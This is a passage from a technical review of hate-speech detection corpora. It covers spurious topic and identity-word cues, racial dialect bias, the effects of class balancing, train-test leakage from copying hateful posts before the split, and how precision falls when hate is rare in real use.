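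In Founta's dataset, the words with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the abusive label are nearly all swear words and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's, the top ten include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because the collectors' searches brought in many sexist tweets about women as football commentators and few ordinary tweets about the game. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were.

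Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words from the data, and the classifier's score within the dataset dropped from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Even the search terms predicted the label, since one hashtag occurred mostly in abusive tweets and another mostly in harmless ones. The classifier still worked without the topic words, so it must have used other cues too, though some of those are probably also artefacts. Wiegand and colleagues looked only at the 100 words with the highest PMI, and two accounts wrote over 70% of the sexist tweets, so some of the remaining cues may be the writing habits of those two users.

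Classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets lost 22 points on average when tested elsewhere, the largest drop of the six. The comparison between sampling methods is less clear. Classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments lost 18 points, mostly on the three focused datasets, but scored 85.8 on Founta's tweets. The boosted datasets also contain the most explicit abuse, so the effect of the sampling method cannot be separated from that of the amount of swearing. Razo and Kübler later found that the text source mattered more than the sampling method.

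### Harmless topics that belong to one platform

Topic artefacts also affect the harmless class. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) studied about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, 9.6% of them toxic. It used a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share without looking at their labels, to find 20 topics. Eleven were about running Wikipedia, with top words such as "page", "edit", "delete" and "copyright". These eleven covered 58% of the harmless comments but 18% of the toxic ones. The same model assigned only 21% of Founta's harmless tweets to them.

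A classifier trained on such data can learn that talk about editing articles is harmless and that anything else is more likely to be abusive. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT only on comments from the eleven topics, it caught many abusive tweets but also flagged a large share of harmless ones. They then trained it on the full dataset, the dataset without the harmless comments from those topics, and the dataset without any comments from those topics. The table gives the percentage of tweets in each class that the classifier labelled correctly.

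| Test tweets | All Wikipedia comments | Without harmless platform comments | Without any platform comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26 | 30 | 28 |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35 | 40 | 32 |
| Harmless (Founta) | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Macro-F1, all test tweets | 89 | 91 | 90 |

The improvements are small, but dropping the harmless platform comments raised accuracy on every class, whereas changing only the ratio of toxic to harmless comments had improved some classes and worsened others. The macro-F1 on Wikipedia test comments stayed at 89 in all three versions, so more than half of the training data could be removed without lowering that score. The overall score also doesn't show how badly the classifier did on sexism and racism, because Founta's abusive tweets make up 72% of the toxic test set.

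MetaHate, which includes Wikipedia comments, shows the same pattern. Piot and colleagues found "article" and "image" among the typical words of its non-hateful posts. Both are top words in one of the Wikipedia topics, along with "delete", "tag" and "copyright", because editors often discuss whether an image may stay in an article. A classifier trained on MetaHate may therefore treat "article" as a sign that a post is harmless, and score a hateful remark about a newspaper article too low. MetaHate users could find these comments and remove some of them even without knowing their source, because a topic model needs only the text.

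### Names of groups

The artefact is most harmful when the words name the people the classifier is meant to protect. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a neural network on 127,820 of the Wikipedia comments and found that it gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced this to how often words such as "gay" occur in toxic comments. The last two columns below are calculated from their percentages and the 9.6% toxic share, and are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

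| Word | Toxic comments with the word | All comments with the word | PMI with "toxic" | Toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 2.6 bits | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 2.3 bits | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.0 bits | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0 bit | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.2 bits | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | −0.6 bits | 6% |

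To test whether this imbalance caused the high scores, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected words to the training data, enough to bring each word's toxic share down to the average. For a control model, they added the same number of random Wikipedia passages instead. They tested all the models on 77,000 generated sentences, half of them toxic, in which only the group's name varied.

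The bias measure is the sum, over all the words tested, of the gap between each word's false-positive rate (the share of harmless sentences wrongly flagged) and the overall rate. It was 74.1 for the original model, 77.7 for the control with random added passages, and 52.9 for the model with the targeted passages. Scores on ordinary comments barely changed. Since the random passages did not help, the improvement came from breaking the link between the words and the label. However, about 70% of the disparity remained, and every added passage was encyclopaedia prose, which differs in style from comments.

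The same problem is worse in other source corpora. In Warner's dataset, where 14% of posts are abusive, Wiegand and colleagues found that almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. Merged corpora inherit these links between identity words and abuse. *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain, 2025) lists "black" among the frequent words of MetaHate's hate class, next to slurs and swear words.

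### African American English

A dialect, like a topic, can stand in for hate. African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many, though not all, African Americans use. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier based on word counts on each of five Twitter datasets. They then ran the classifiers on tweets from two groups of users, identified with a language model that links words to census data for the places where people tweet. One group, with 1.1 million tweets, mostly used wording typical of Black neighbourhoods, and the other, with 14.5 million tweets, mostly used wording typical of white ones.

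| Training dataset | Predicted class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson (2017) | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta (2018) | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
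| Founta (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Racism in Waseem and Hovy's data was the only class that the classifiers assigned less often to black-aligned tweets, at 0.1% against 0.3% for the other group. Nobody had labelled the tweets in the two groups, so the rates are not error rates, and some of the difference may reflect how often people in each group swear. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same word, such as a common sexist insult, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

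MetaHate contains all five training datasets, with about 160,000 entries before deduplication. Merging can dilute a quirk found in one source, but it cannot cancel a bias that all the sources share, and may even strengthen it. If African American English is more common in a merged corpus's tweets than in its Wikipedia comments, and the tweets are more often labelled hateful, the dialect becomes stronger evidence for the hateful label, just as "immigrants" did in the two-corpus example.

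Part of the bias comes from annotation. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled offensive by classifiers trained on widely used datasets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate this dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

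In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) sorted 75,023 of Founta's tweets into 30 topics to find the subject matter behind the bias. Only two topics were strongly tied to the abusive label. One consisted of angry outbursts, personal attacks and pornography, and was slightly less common in African American English. The other consisted of casual swearing, and its expected share of a tweet rose steeply with the probability that the tweet was in this dialect, to more than half at 80%. Many of that topic's typical tweets were not clearly meant to abuse anyone. The dialect detector may rely on the same words as the annotators, which would exaggerate the link.

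### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent audits still find both biases, though most study systems trained on different data from the classifiers above. The closest case is toxic-bert, a widely used model trained on the Jigsaw Wikipedia comments. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios do not show how many posts a site would remove, because that depends, as Ghimire stresses, on the threshold its staff choose.

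Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found a related problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The models matched human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English, and often gave these texts lower scores than equivalent ones in mainstream English.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited commercial moderation services and found that they relied too heavily on identity words. It scored how the output changed when only the group's name changed, with negative values indicating over-flagging. The average score was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader "LGBTQ+". The services also often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latin American people, which the audit attributes to a shortage of such examples in the training data.

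*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined guardrails, which check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and the filters that remove harmful text from training data. Both over-flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. People shown the flagged text would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

Topic artefacts in a test set can make a model look more biased than it is. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that GLM, a large language model, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which only some groups have, so the test was harder for some groups. When the wording stayed the same and only the group changed, the excess error rate for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with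 an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8. Differences in how often the model missed hate against each group did not shrink in this way.

### Which words are real evidence

Some of these words, such as slurs, do indicate hate, which is an objection to treating them as artefacts. For this reason, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) excludes the words of a hate-speech lexicon when it searches for artefacts in Davidson's 2017 tweets. The most influential remaining features for misclassified tweets included the full stop, the @ sign and "the", none of which indicates hate.

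In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) checked three datasets against lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 profanities. Their counts show how well a slur or swear word indicates hate, and the table gives the counts for the two datasets that have a hate category.

| Tweets | Number | Labelled hateful | Labelled hateful or offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, with a listed word | 24,563 | 5.7% | 84% |
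| Davidson, without | 220 | 10.0% | 22% |
| Founta, with a listed word | 31,945 | 8.4% | 83% |
| Founta, without | 68,051 | 3.4% | 8% |

A listed word in a tweet is strong evidence that annotators found the tweet offensive. It is weak evidence of hate in Founta's data and no evidence of hate in Davidson's, where 99% of tweets contain a listed word because the collectors searched for such words. Whether swearing is a real cue or an artefact therefore depends on how the merged corpus maps the source labels.

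Ramponi and Tonelli tried to sort the cues systematically. They took datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, computed each word's PMI with hate separately on each platform, then rescaled the scores and averaged them. Averaging lowers the ranking of words associated with hate on only one platform, such as "RT", which marks a retweet. The method would also expose the "immigrants" artefact, because the word's PMI with hate is zero within each corpus. A compiler can use it only with a record of where each post came from, which MetaHate lacks.

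Two annotators then sorted the 200 highest-ranked words and word fragments by whether they were potentially hateful and whether they referred to a minority. They classed slurs, swear words and words such as "kill" as authentic, "Muslim", "women" and "jews" as spurious identity words, and "people", "country" and "illegal" as other spurious words. Their agreement was a kappa of 0.69 before discussion and 0.83 after. Statistics cannot replace human judgement in this sorting because "jews" and "women" predict hate across platforms, even though most people who use these words are not attacking anyone.

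Ramponi and Tonelli trained BERT on each platform, either on the original text or on text in which they had deleted the spurious words or masked them with one special symbol. They tested each model on the other three platforms. The averages over the twelve pairs of platforms are:

| Training text | Macro-F1 | Harmless posts with identity words wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0 | 23.6% |
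| Identity words deleted | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity words masked | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other spurious words masked | 63.9 | 23.2% |

Masking the identity words halved the false alarms but lowered macro-F1 by two points. The drop suggests that these words carry some real information, since hate speech attacks groups and a post that names one is more likely to be hateful than one that doesn't. Masking the other spurious words changed almost nothing on average, but that group covered only words among the top 200, and topics like football were probably rare in these carefully sampled datasets. Later researchers have tried to keep the information while removing the shortcut, for instance by generating training data in which no single word predicts the label.

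## What balancing the classes does

Compilers remove suspicious words less often than they make the hateful and harmless classes equal in size, which is a cruder change. When 82% of the training posts are harmless, as in the Curated Hate Speech Dataset, a classifier is penalised little for labelling posts "not hate" whenever the evidence is mixed, so it misses much of the hate. Balancing increases the penalty for those misses. But it does not remove the link between a post's source and its label, and some ways of balancing add a new artefact or leak.

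### Four ways to balance

Suppose a corpus has 200 hateful posts and 800 harmless ones. In undersampling, the compiler drops harmless posts at random until 200 remain. In oversampling, the compiler copies hateful posts until there are 800. Augmentation also brings the hateful posts to 800, but with altered copies instead of exact ones. Loss weighting keeps the data unchanged and multiplies the training error on each hateful post by four, because there are four times as many harmless posts.

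| Method | Hateful rows | Harmless rows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | 200 | 200 | Loses 600 harmless posts |
| Oversampling | 800 | 800 | Repeats every hateful post four times |
| Augmentation | 800 | 800 | 600 of the hateful rows are machine edits |
| Loss weighting | 200, each counting four times | 800 | A few posts have a large influence on training |

Including a post four times adds as much to the total error as multiplying its error by four. SMOTE, a common variant of oversampling, represents each example as a list of numbers and creates new points between neighbouring examples of the smaller class. These points are not readable posts, so *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* uses word counts to map each one to a similar text, which probably comes close to copying existing posts.

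### Why the differences between sources remain

The odds of hate in a group of posts are the number of hateful posts divided by the number of harmless ones. Balancing a whole corpus multiplies the odds in every source by the same factor:

odds after = *c* × odds before, where *c* = harmless posts in the corpus / hateful posts in the corpus

With undersampling or augmentation, this holds on average if the compiler randomly chooses which posts to drop or alter. In the unified Twitter set of Antypas and Camacho-Collados, *c* is 55,651 / 27,579, or about 2.02.

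| Source corpus | Hateful share before | Odds before | Odds after | Hateful share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | 8.3% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 15.5% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 32.9% | 0.49 | 0.99 | 49.7% |
| HatEval | 41.9% | 0.72 | 1.45 | 59.2% |
| Waseem and Hovy | 77.9% | 3.5 | 7.1 | 87.6% |
| East Asian prejudice | 97.3% | 35 | 72 | 98.6% |

The odds of hate in HatEval are 7.9 times those in OLID both before and after balancing. A tweet that resembles HatEval is still much more likely to be hateful than one that resembles OLID, so a classifier can lower its error by recognising the source.

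A rule that gives every tweet the majority label of its source corpus shows how much a classifier could gain by recognising the source. Before balancing, the rule is 79% accurate, 12 points better than always answering "not hate" (67%). After balancing, HatEval and Founta's corpus switch to a hateful majority, so the rule labels all tweets from five corpora "hate". It then correctly labels 16,809 of the 27,579 hateful tweets (61%) and 46,489 of the 55,651 harmless ones (84%). Because the classes are now equally large, its accuracy is the average of these two percentages, 72%, which is 22 points better than guessing (50%).

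Balancing does not make a tweet's source a stronger clue, though. Ranking the tweets by their source's share of hate gives an AUC of 0.81 before and after balancing, because AUC compares one hateful tweet with one harmless tweet and so does not depend on the class sizes. The lead grows because always giving the same answer works worse on the balanced corpus. A classifier that cannot read the content well can therefore gain more from the source there than in the original corpus.

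The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's decisions. Suppose a classifier's probabilities fit the data well and it flags posts with a probability of hate above 50%. After balancing, it flags a post exactly when the original odds exceed 1/*c*, which means an original probability above 1/(1 + *c*). This threshold equals the corpus's overall share of hate, 33.1% in the Twitter set and 17.8% in the Curated Hate Speech Dataset. HatEval and Founta's corpus, whose shares of hate exceed 33.1%, became majority hate after balancing, whereas Measuring Hate Speech, at 32.9%, narrowly did not. In this idealised case, training on the original data and lowering the threshold would give the same decisions. Real classifiers depart from this ideal because undersampling discards information and oversampling encourages memorisation.

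### Balancing inside each source

The compiler has to balance each source corpus separately to break the link between origin and label. This means keeping all of the corpus's smaller class and an equally large sample of its larger class. A rule that predicts the label from the source alone then scores 50%, no better than guessing.

Balancing the unified Twitter set as a whole by undersampling would leave 55,158 of its 83,230 tweets, while balancing each source separately leaves 34,986, or 42%. Balancing by source removes all the tweets from Ousidhoum and colleagues, because none of them is harmless, and leaves only 105 of the 3,727 hateful tweets about East Asians. It removes 10,086 hateful tweets overall, more than a third of the total, including most of the examples of anti-Asian prejudice.

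To remove the association between source and label, every source must have the same share of hateful tweets, but that share need not be one half. If every source had one hateful tweet for every two harmless ones, the compiler could keep about 46,000 tweets. About 15,350 of them would be hateful, compared with 17,493 if the classes were equal. The better choice depends on whether the classifier needs more hateful examples or more harmless ones.

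Weighting keeps all the data, but it makes training depend heavily on the few examples in a small class. Balancing the East Asian corpus by weights alone would mean counting each of its 105 harmless tweets about 35 times as much as a hateful one. One mislabelled tweet among them could then affect training as much as 35 correctly labelled hateful tweets. Weighting also cannot balance a source that has only one class.

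Equal class shares across sources also leave artefacts within each source untouched. In the data of Waseem and Hovy, for instance, "football" would still be associated with the sexism label. The method requires knowing which source each post came from, so users of MetaHate, which does not give this information, cannot apply it.

### How much balancing improves a classifier

*Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* tested SMOTE combined with loss weighting on six classifiers. It applied both only to the training data, so the test posts kept their original mix of classes. The table gives the results on the paper's merged set and on one of its parts, Hate Corpus, which consists of tweets from extremist groups. Much of the hate in these tweets is implicit.

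| Macro-F1, without → with SMOTE and weighting | Merged set | Hate Corpus alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delta TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 77.7 → 77.9 | 41.2 → 38.2 |
| DistilBERT | 83.6 → 84.1 | 44.4 → 36.9 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 85.7 → 85.3 | 48.7 → 41.8 |
| RoBERTa | 85.6 → 85.9 | 48.0 → 39.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.3 → 86.7 | 48.3 → 56.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 80.4 → 80.5 | 49.0 → 54.0 |

Balancing the classes moved no score on the merged set by more than half a point. On Hate Corpus, it lowered macro-F1 for four of the six classifiers and raised it for the two largest. Accuracy on Hate Corpus fell for all six, as one would expect if they had begun to flag many more tweets. DistilBERT's fell from 69% to 48%.

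The standard training of the neural models already included some balanced sampling, so the experiment may understate what balancing adds to a model trained with none. On Hate Corpus, the word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.31 before balancing, which is worse than guessing, so the results there are a poor guide to balancing in general. The small changes on the merged set still fit the threshold argument. The survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) also asks whether oversampling adds anything to a strong classifier with a well-chosen threshold, although its independent evidence comes from tables of numbers, not text.

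The strongest evidence for balancing comes from a side experiment by Khurana and colleagues. Their models trained on Dynamic Hate, which is 54% hateful, had detected more of the hate in other datasets than any of their other models. To learn why, they trained the model fBERT on two reduced versions of the data.

| Training set | Hateful | Not hateful | Effect on hate found in other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
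| Original | 17,740 | 15,184 | – |
| Smaller, same balance | 7,537 | 6,463 | Slightly lower |
| Hateful posts cut to about a tenth | 1,687 | 15,184 | Clearly lower |

The third set has more posts in total than the second, so a shortage of data overall cannot explain the drop. Khurana and colleagues conclude that a large number of hateful examples is essential. But their test measures only how many of the hateful posts a model finds, and a model trained on less hate flags fewer posts of every kind. Cutting the hateful posts from 17,740 to 1,687 divides the odds of hate by about 10.5. A post that the original model gives a 90% probability (odds of 9) would drop to about 46% and go unflagged, even if the new model had learned to recognise hate equally well.

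Separating the two explanations would require a run with 1,687 posts in each class, or the imbalanced model with a lower threshold. Khurana and colleagues report neither. Their result is good evidence against combining training data that contains little hate with the usual 50% threshold, but weaker evidence that the classes must be equal. Antypas and Camacho-Collados also report better scores on a new test set after training on small balanced samples of their corpus, but only 20 of the 171 tweets in that test set are hateful.

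In some comparisons, a gain credited to balancing may come from the test data. Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection: Evaluating 38 Models* (2025), trained the language model RoBERTa on several versions of the Curated Hate Speech Dataset. It reached 91.89% accuracy on a balanced set of 267,388 raw posts and 90.72% on the full unbalanced set of 451,709 cleaned posts, and they conclude that balanced, unprocessed sets of moderate size do better. But they computed each score by cross-validation within its own dataset, so the test posts differ as well as the training posts. Always answering "not hate" would score 82% on the unbalanced set and 50% on the balanced one.

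Duplicates may also have raised the score on the balanced set. Abusaqer and colleagues say they removed duplicates from the cleaned version, but they describe the raw version only as filtered to English and balanced. Piot and colleagues removed a third of the posts when they deduplicated their copy of the corpus, which probably came from the same raw folder. To compare the versions fairly, one would set aside a single group of test posts, remove their copies from all the training data, and then train on each version.

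### When only the hateful posts are edited

Mody and colleagues also published a balanced version of the Curated Hate Speech Dataset with 726,120 samples. They dropped some non-hateful sentences and added altered copies of hateful ones, made either by using BERT to replace or insert words that fit the context or by swapping words for synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. The dataset's download page mentions only downsampling, but the balanced version is larger than the original, which had 451,709 sentences, so it must contain generated text.

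If the two classes are equal, each has 363,060 sentences. The cleaned corpus had only 80,250 hateful sentences, so the other 282,810, or 78% of the hateful class, must be machine-edited copies, about 3.5 for each original. The non-hateful class would have none. The edited share depends on the file that Mody and colleagues started from. If that file had the 133,694 hateful English posts that Abusaqer and colleagues took from the raw data, the share would be 63%.

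Editing only one class makes the traces of editing a clue to the label, like a placeholder that occurs mostly in one source. A synonym program may replace "dog" with "domestic dog", and BERT may insert a word that fits the grammar but not the writer's style. Suppose such odd phrases occur in 30% of edited sentences and 2% of unedited ones. With 78% of the hateful class edited, about 24% of hateful sentences would contain one, against 2% of harmless sentences, so 92% of the sentences with an odd phrase would be hateful. Real posts have not been edited this way, so the same phrase in them would be no evidence of hate.

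A classifier that recognised every edit would also undo the balancing. It could correctly label every edited sentence "hate". Of the 443,310 unedited sentences, 80,250 (18%) are hateful, about the same share as in the original corpus. On these sentences, which resemble real posts, the classifier would have as much reason as before to answer "not hate" when in doubt.

Mody and colleagues report no test of how far this happens. Someone who has the file could train a second classifier to separate the edited hateful sentences from the original ones. If it does no better than guessing, the edits leave no usable trace. A compiler can avoid the problem by editing both classes at the same rate, or by dropping harmless sentences instead of generating new ones.

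The mental-health corpus of Boulila and colleagues has the same one-sided design. They generated 34,500 of its 35,000 records on schizophrenia by editing only 500 posts. Edits also make up 73% of the records on depression, but none of the 127,276 records on suicidal ideation. Boulila and colleagues kept the edits out of their test data, so traces of the editing cannot raise the test score, but a model can still learn those traces in training.

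A compiler can keep edits out of the test data only by separating training from test posts before editing. Mody and colleagues supply five ready-made parts for cross-validation, and their descriptions leave unclear whether they split the corpus before or after editing it. They report dividing the sentences after creating the "preprocessed dataset", their name for the unbalanced corpus. But they also describe the parts as roughly balanced between the classes, and parts cut from a corpus with 17.8% hate would not be.

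Counting the sentences in each part would show which version of the corpus the parts came from. Parts cut from the unbalanced corpus would have about 90,300 sentences each, and parts cut from the augmented one about 145,200. If they have about 32,100, Mody and colleagues balanced the classes only by dropping sentences. Until someone has counted them, users should make their own split from the unbalanced file.

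### Copies made before the split

Copying hateful posts before a random split causes the same leakage as undetected duplicates. If the compiler makes *k* copies of every hateful post, counting the original, and puts a share *q* of all rows in the test set, a copy there lacks a twin in training only when the other *k* − 1 copies are in the test set too. The chance of at least one twin in training is therefore

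1 − *q*^(*k* − 1)

For three copies and a test share of 15%, this is 1 − 0.15², or 97.75%.

From the same numbers, Arango and colleagues calculate in their appendix the chance that a tweet has copies on both sides of the split, which is 1 − 0.15³ − 0.85³, or 38.25%. This is correct, but it covers all the hateful tweets in the corpus, including the 61% whose three copies all land in the training data and so never appear in the test. Nearly all the copies that do appear in the test have another copy in training.

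The difference matters because Arango and colleagues use 38% as the recall of a lookup rule, which labels a test tweet "hate" if the same text occurs in the training data and "not hate" otherwise. The rule makes no errors on harmless tweets, which have no copies, and they calculate an average F1 of 66% for it. However, the recall on test rows is 97.75%, which gives an average F1 of 99% when the classes are equally large. A program that understands nothing about language could therefore score almost perfectly, so their objection to the practice is much stronger than they claimed.

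The same problem affected a real classifier, a 2018 neural network by Sweta Agrawal and Amit Awekar. They had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data, and the network's score fell from 94% to 80% in the rerun. The table breaks down the fall by class.

| F1 | Copied before the split | Copied in training data only | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither racist nor sexist | 93.4 | 88.3 | 5.1 |
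| Racist | 95.4 | 75.0 | 20.4 |
| Sexist | 94.6 | 75.5 | 19.1 |
| Macro-F1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 14.9 |

The drop is about four times as large for the two classes with copies as for the class without them, as expected if the network had memorised tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had credited oversampling with raising F1 from about 70 to over 90. Since the correct procedure gives about 80, roughly half the gain came from leakage. The other half may be a real benefit of oversampling, but the figure of 70 comes from the original experiments, not the rerun, so it is only a rough baseline.

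Augmented copies leak in the same way, even though their wording differs. In the mental-health corpus, each original post on anxiety had an average of 6.7 altered copies. For groups of this size, the formula predicts that practically every test record in a random split will have another version of the same post in the training set. Boulila and colleagues found one for 99.5% of the test records on anxiety, 94.7% of those on depression, where the groups were smaller, and all of those on schizophrenia. They found none for suicidal ideation, the class without copies.

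Hammad and Rababah studied mental-health posts that earlier researchers had cut into segments and oversampled before dividing them into training and test sets. Splitting by original post and oversampling only the training data reduced macro-F1 from about 0.96 to 0.67. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a 2021 review found the same problem in more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth, whose near-perfect scores fell sharply once the reviewers split the data before oversampling.

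The size of the effect varies with the data. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a benchmark on tables of numbers, duplicates on both sides of the split raised AUC by 4.8 points on one dataset and 3.6 on another. AUC had little room to rise on datasets where it was already close to 1 without leakage. The paper still ranks repeated records as the most concerning leak and recommends splitting the data first, then carrying out every data-dependent step within the training part.

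This order is easy to get wrong because balancing looks like part of cleaning. *From BERT to Qwen* (2025) describes balancing the Curated Hate Speech Dataset as a preprocessing step that drops posts from the larger class and copies posts from the smaller one. Whether copying at this stage does harm depends on when the data is split. The paper also repeats the swapped class counts from the dataset's abstract and reports that 82% of the sentences are hateful.

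### From balanced data to rare hate

Balancing the test data changes what the scores mean. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so it finds 80 of every 100 hateful posts and wrongly flags 10 of every 100 harmless ones. Its precision also depends on the prevalence π:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

The table applies this to 100,000 posts.

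| Hateful posts | Hateful posts found | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | F1 on hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced data) | 40,000 | 5,000 | 89% | 0.84 |
| 20.6% (as in MetaHate) | 16,480 | 7,940 | 67% | 0.73 |
| 3% | 2,400 | 9,700 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% | 0.02 |

The classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate in every row. On balanced data, nine of every ten posts it flags are hateful, but at a prevalence of 1%, more than nine of every ten are harmless. To reach even 50% precision at 1% prevalence with the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, a twelfth of its current rate.

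The limited evidence on real prevalence suggests that it is low. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, put abusive content in ordinary use at probably under 1%, depending on the community. Hate speech should be rarer still, since abuse is a broader category. In the 63 training datasets they reviewed, the average share of abuse was 36.7%, ranging from 1% to 100%. Two datasets whose maker had not searched for abuse were at the bottom of this range.

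The average doesn't show how much the proportion of hate speech varies between sites. In the Stormfront dataset, for example, 11% of the sentences are hateful. Anyone who wants to know how a classifier will perform on a particular site therefore needs a random sample of that site's posts, labelled by people.

If the prevalence is known, a simple formula corrects the classifier's probabilities. Let π be the share of hate in the training data after balancing and π′ the share where the classifier will be used. Then

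odds in use = odds from the classifier × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

With balanced training data, the second fraction is 1. For π′ = 1%, the first is 1/99. A post that the classifier gives a 90% probability of hate has odds of 9, which become 9/99, or a probability of about 8%. Only posts scored above 99% are then more likely hateful than not. Raising the threshold to that level does not make the classifier better at telling hateful posts from others. It reduces false alarms, but the classifier also finds fewer hateful posts.

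A second formula serves researchers who want to estimate how common hate is. A classifier with the rates above would flag 10.7% of posts when only 1% are hateful, so the raw share of flagged posts is nearly eleven times too high. Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

which is (0.107 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 1%. The estimate is fragile, though. If the true false-positive rate on the site were 10.5% instead of 10%, the formula would return 1.7%, an error of 70% caused by half a percentage point.

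Both formulas assume that the hateful and harmless posts in the training data each resemble those the classifier sees in use, and that only their proportions differ. Merged corpora break this assumption because their hateful posts come largely from searches for slurs and heated topics, and many of their harmless posts are discussions between Wikipedia editors. A false-positive rate measured on these harmless posts may be far from the rate on a football forum.

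The first formula also needs a classifier whose probabilities are accurate, so that 90% of the posts it scores at 90% are hateful. This accuracy may not carry over to new data. Boulila and colleagues found that their combined classifier was underconfident on posts from its own merged corpus and overconfident on posts from an outside one. Adjusting the scores to fit the merged corpus would have made the outside scores even more overconfident.

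## How merged classifiers perform on other communities

People use hate-speech classifiers on posts unlike those in the training data, such as posts from a forum with its own slang or tweets from a country that the source corpora barely cover. A classifier's published score may be a poor guide to its performance on such posts, depending on which posts the researchers tested it on.

### What each kind of test can show

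| Test | Test posts | What a good score shows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pooled split | A random share of the merged corpus | The classifier has learned the merged corpus | Whether it recognises hate or the source |
| Per-source test | The same posts, scored one source at a time | It can separate hateful from harmless posts within familiar sources | How it does on unfamiliar sources |
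| Cross-dataset test | A dataset other than the training dataset | Some of what it learned carries over | Whether errors come from new kinds of posts or from different labelling rules |
| Held-out-source test | One source corpus, with all the others in training | Pooled training prepares it for an unfamiliar source | Whether a close relative of the test source stayed in training |
| Representative sample | Random posts from a platform | It works at the real prevalence | How it does on other platforms and dates |
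| Hand-written cases, such as HateCheck | Short sentences that each test one ability | It can handle negation, counter-speech and so on | How often such sentences occur in real use |

Papers often compare scores from different tests. El-Bahnasawi reports a macro-F1 of 0.85 on 10,000 random posts from his merged corpus, and concludes that his model outperforms Antypas and Camacho-Collados's model, which scored 0.707. But 0.707 is an average of per-source scores on other data. The rule that uses only a tweet's source corpus scores 28 points lower when per-source scores are averaged than when tweets are pooled, a drop about twice the gap between these two models.

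### Training on every source at once

Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained four pretrained language models and a support vector machine on Twitter data from each of 12 source corpora, then from all the sources together. For each model, they also drew a small sample from all the sources, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, and made it the same size as the single source that had worked best for that model.

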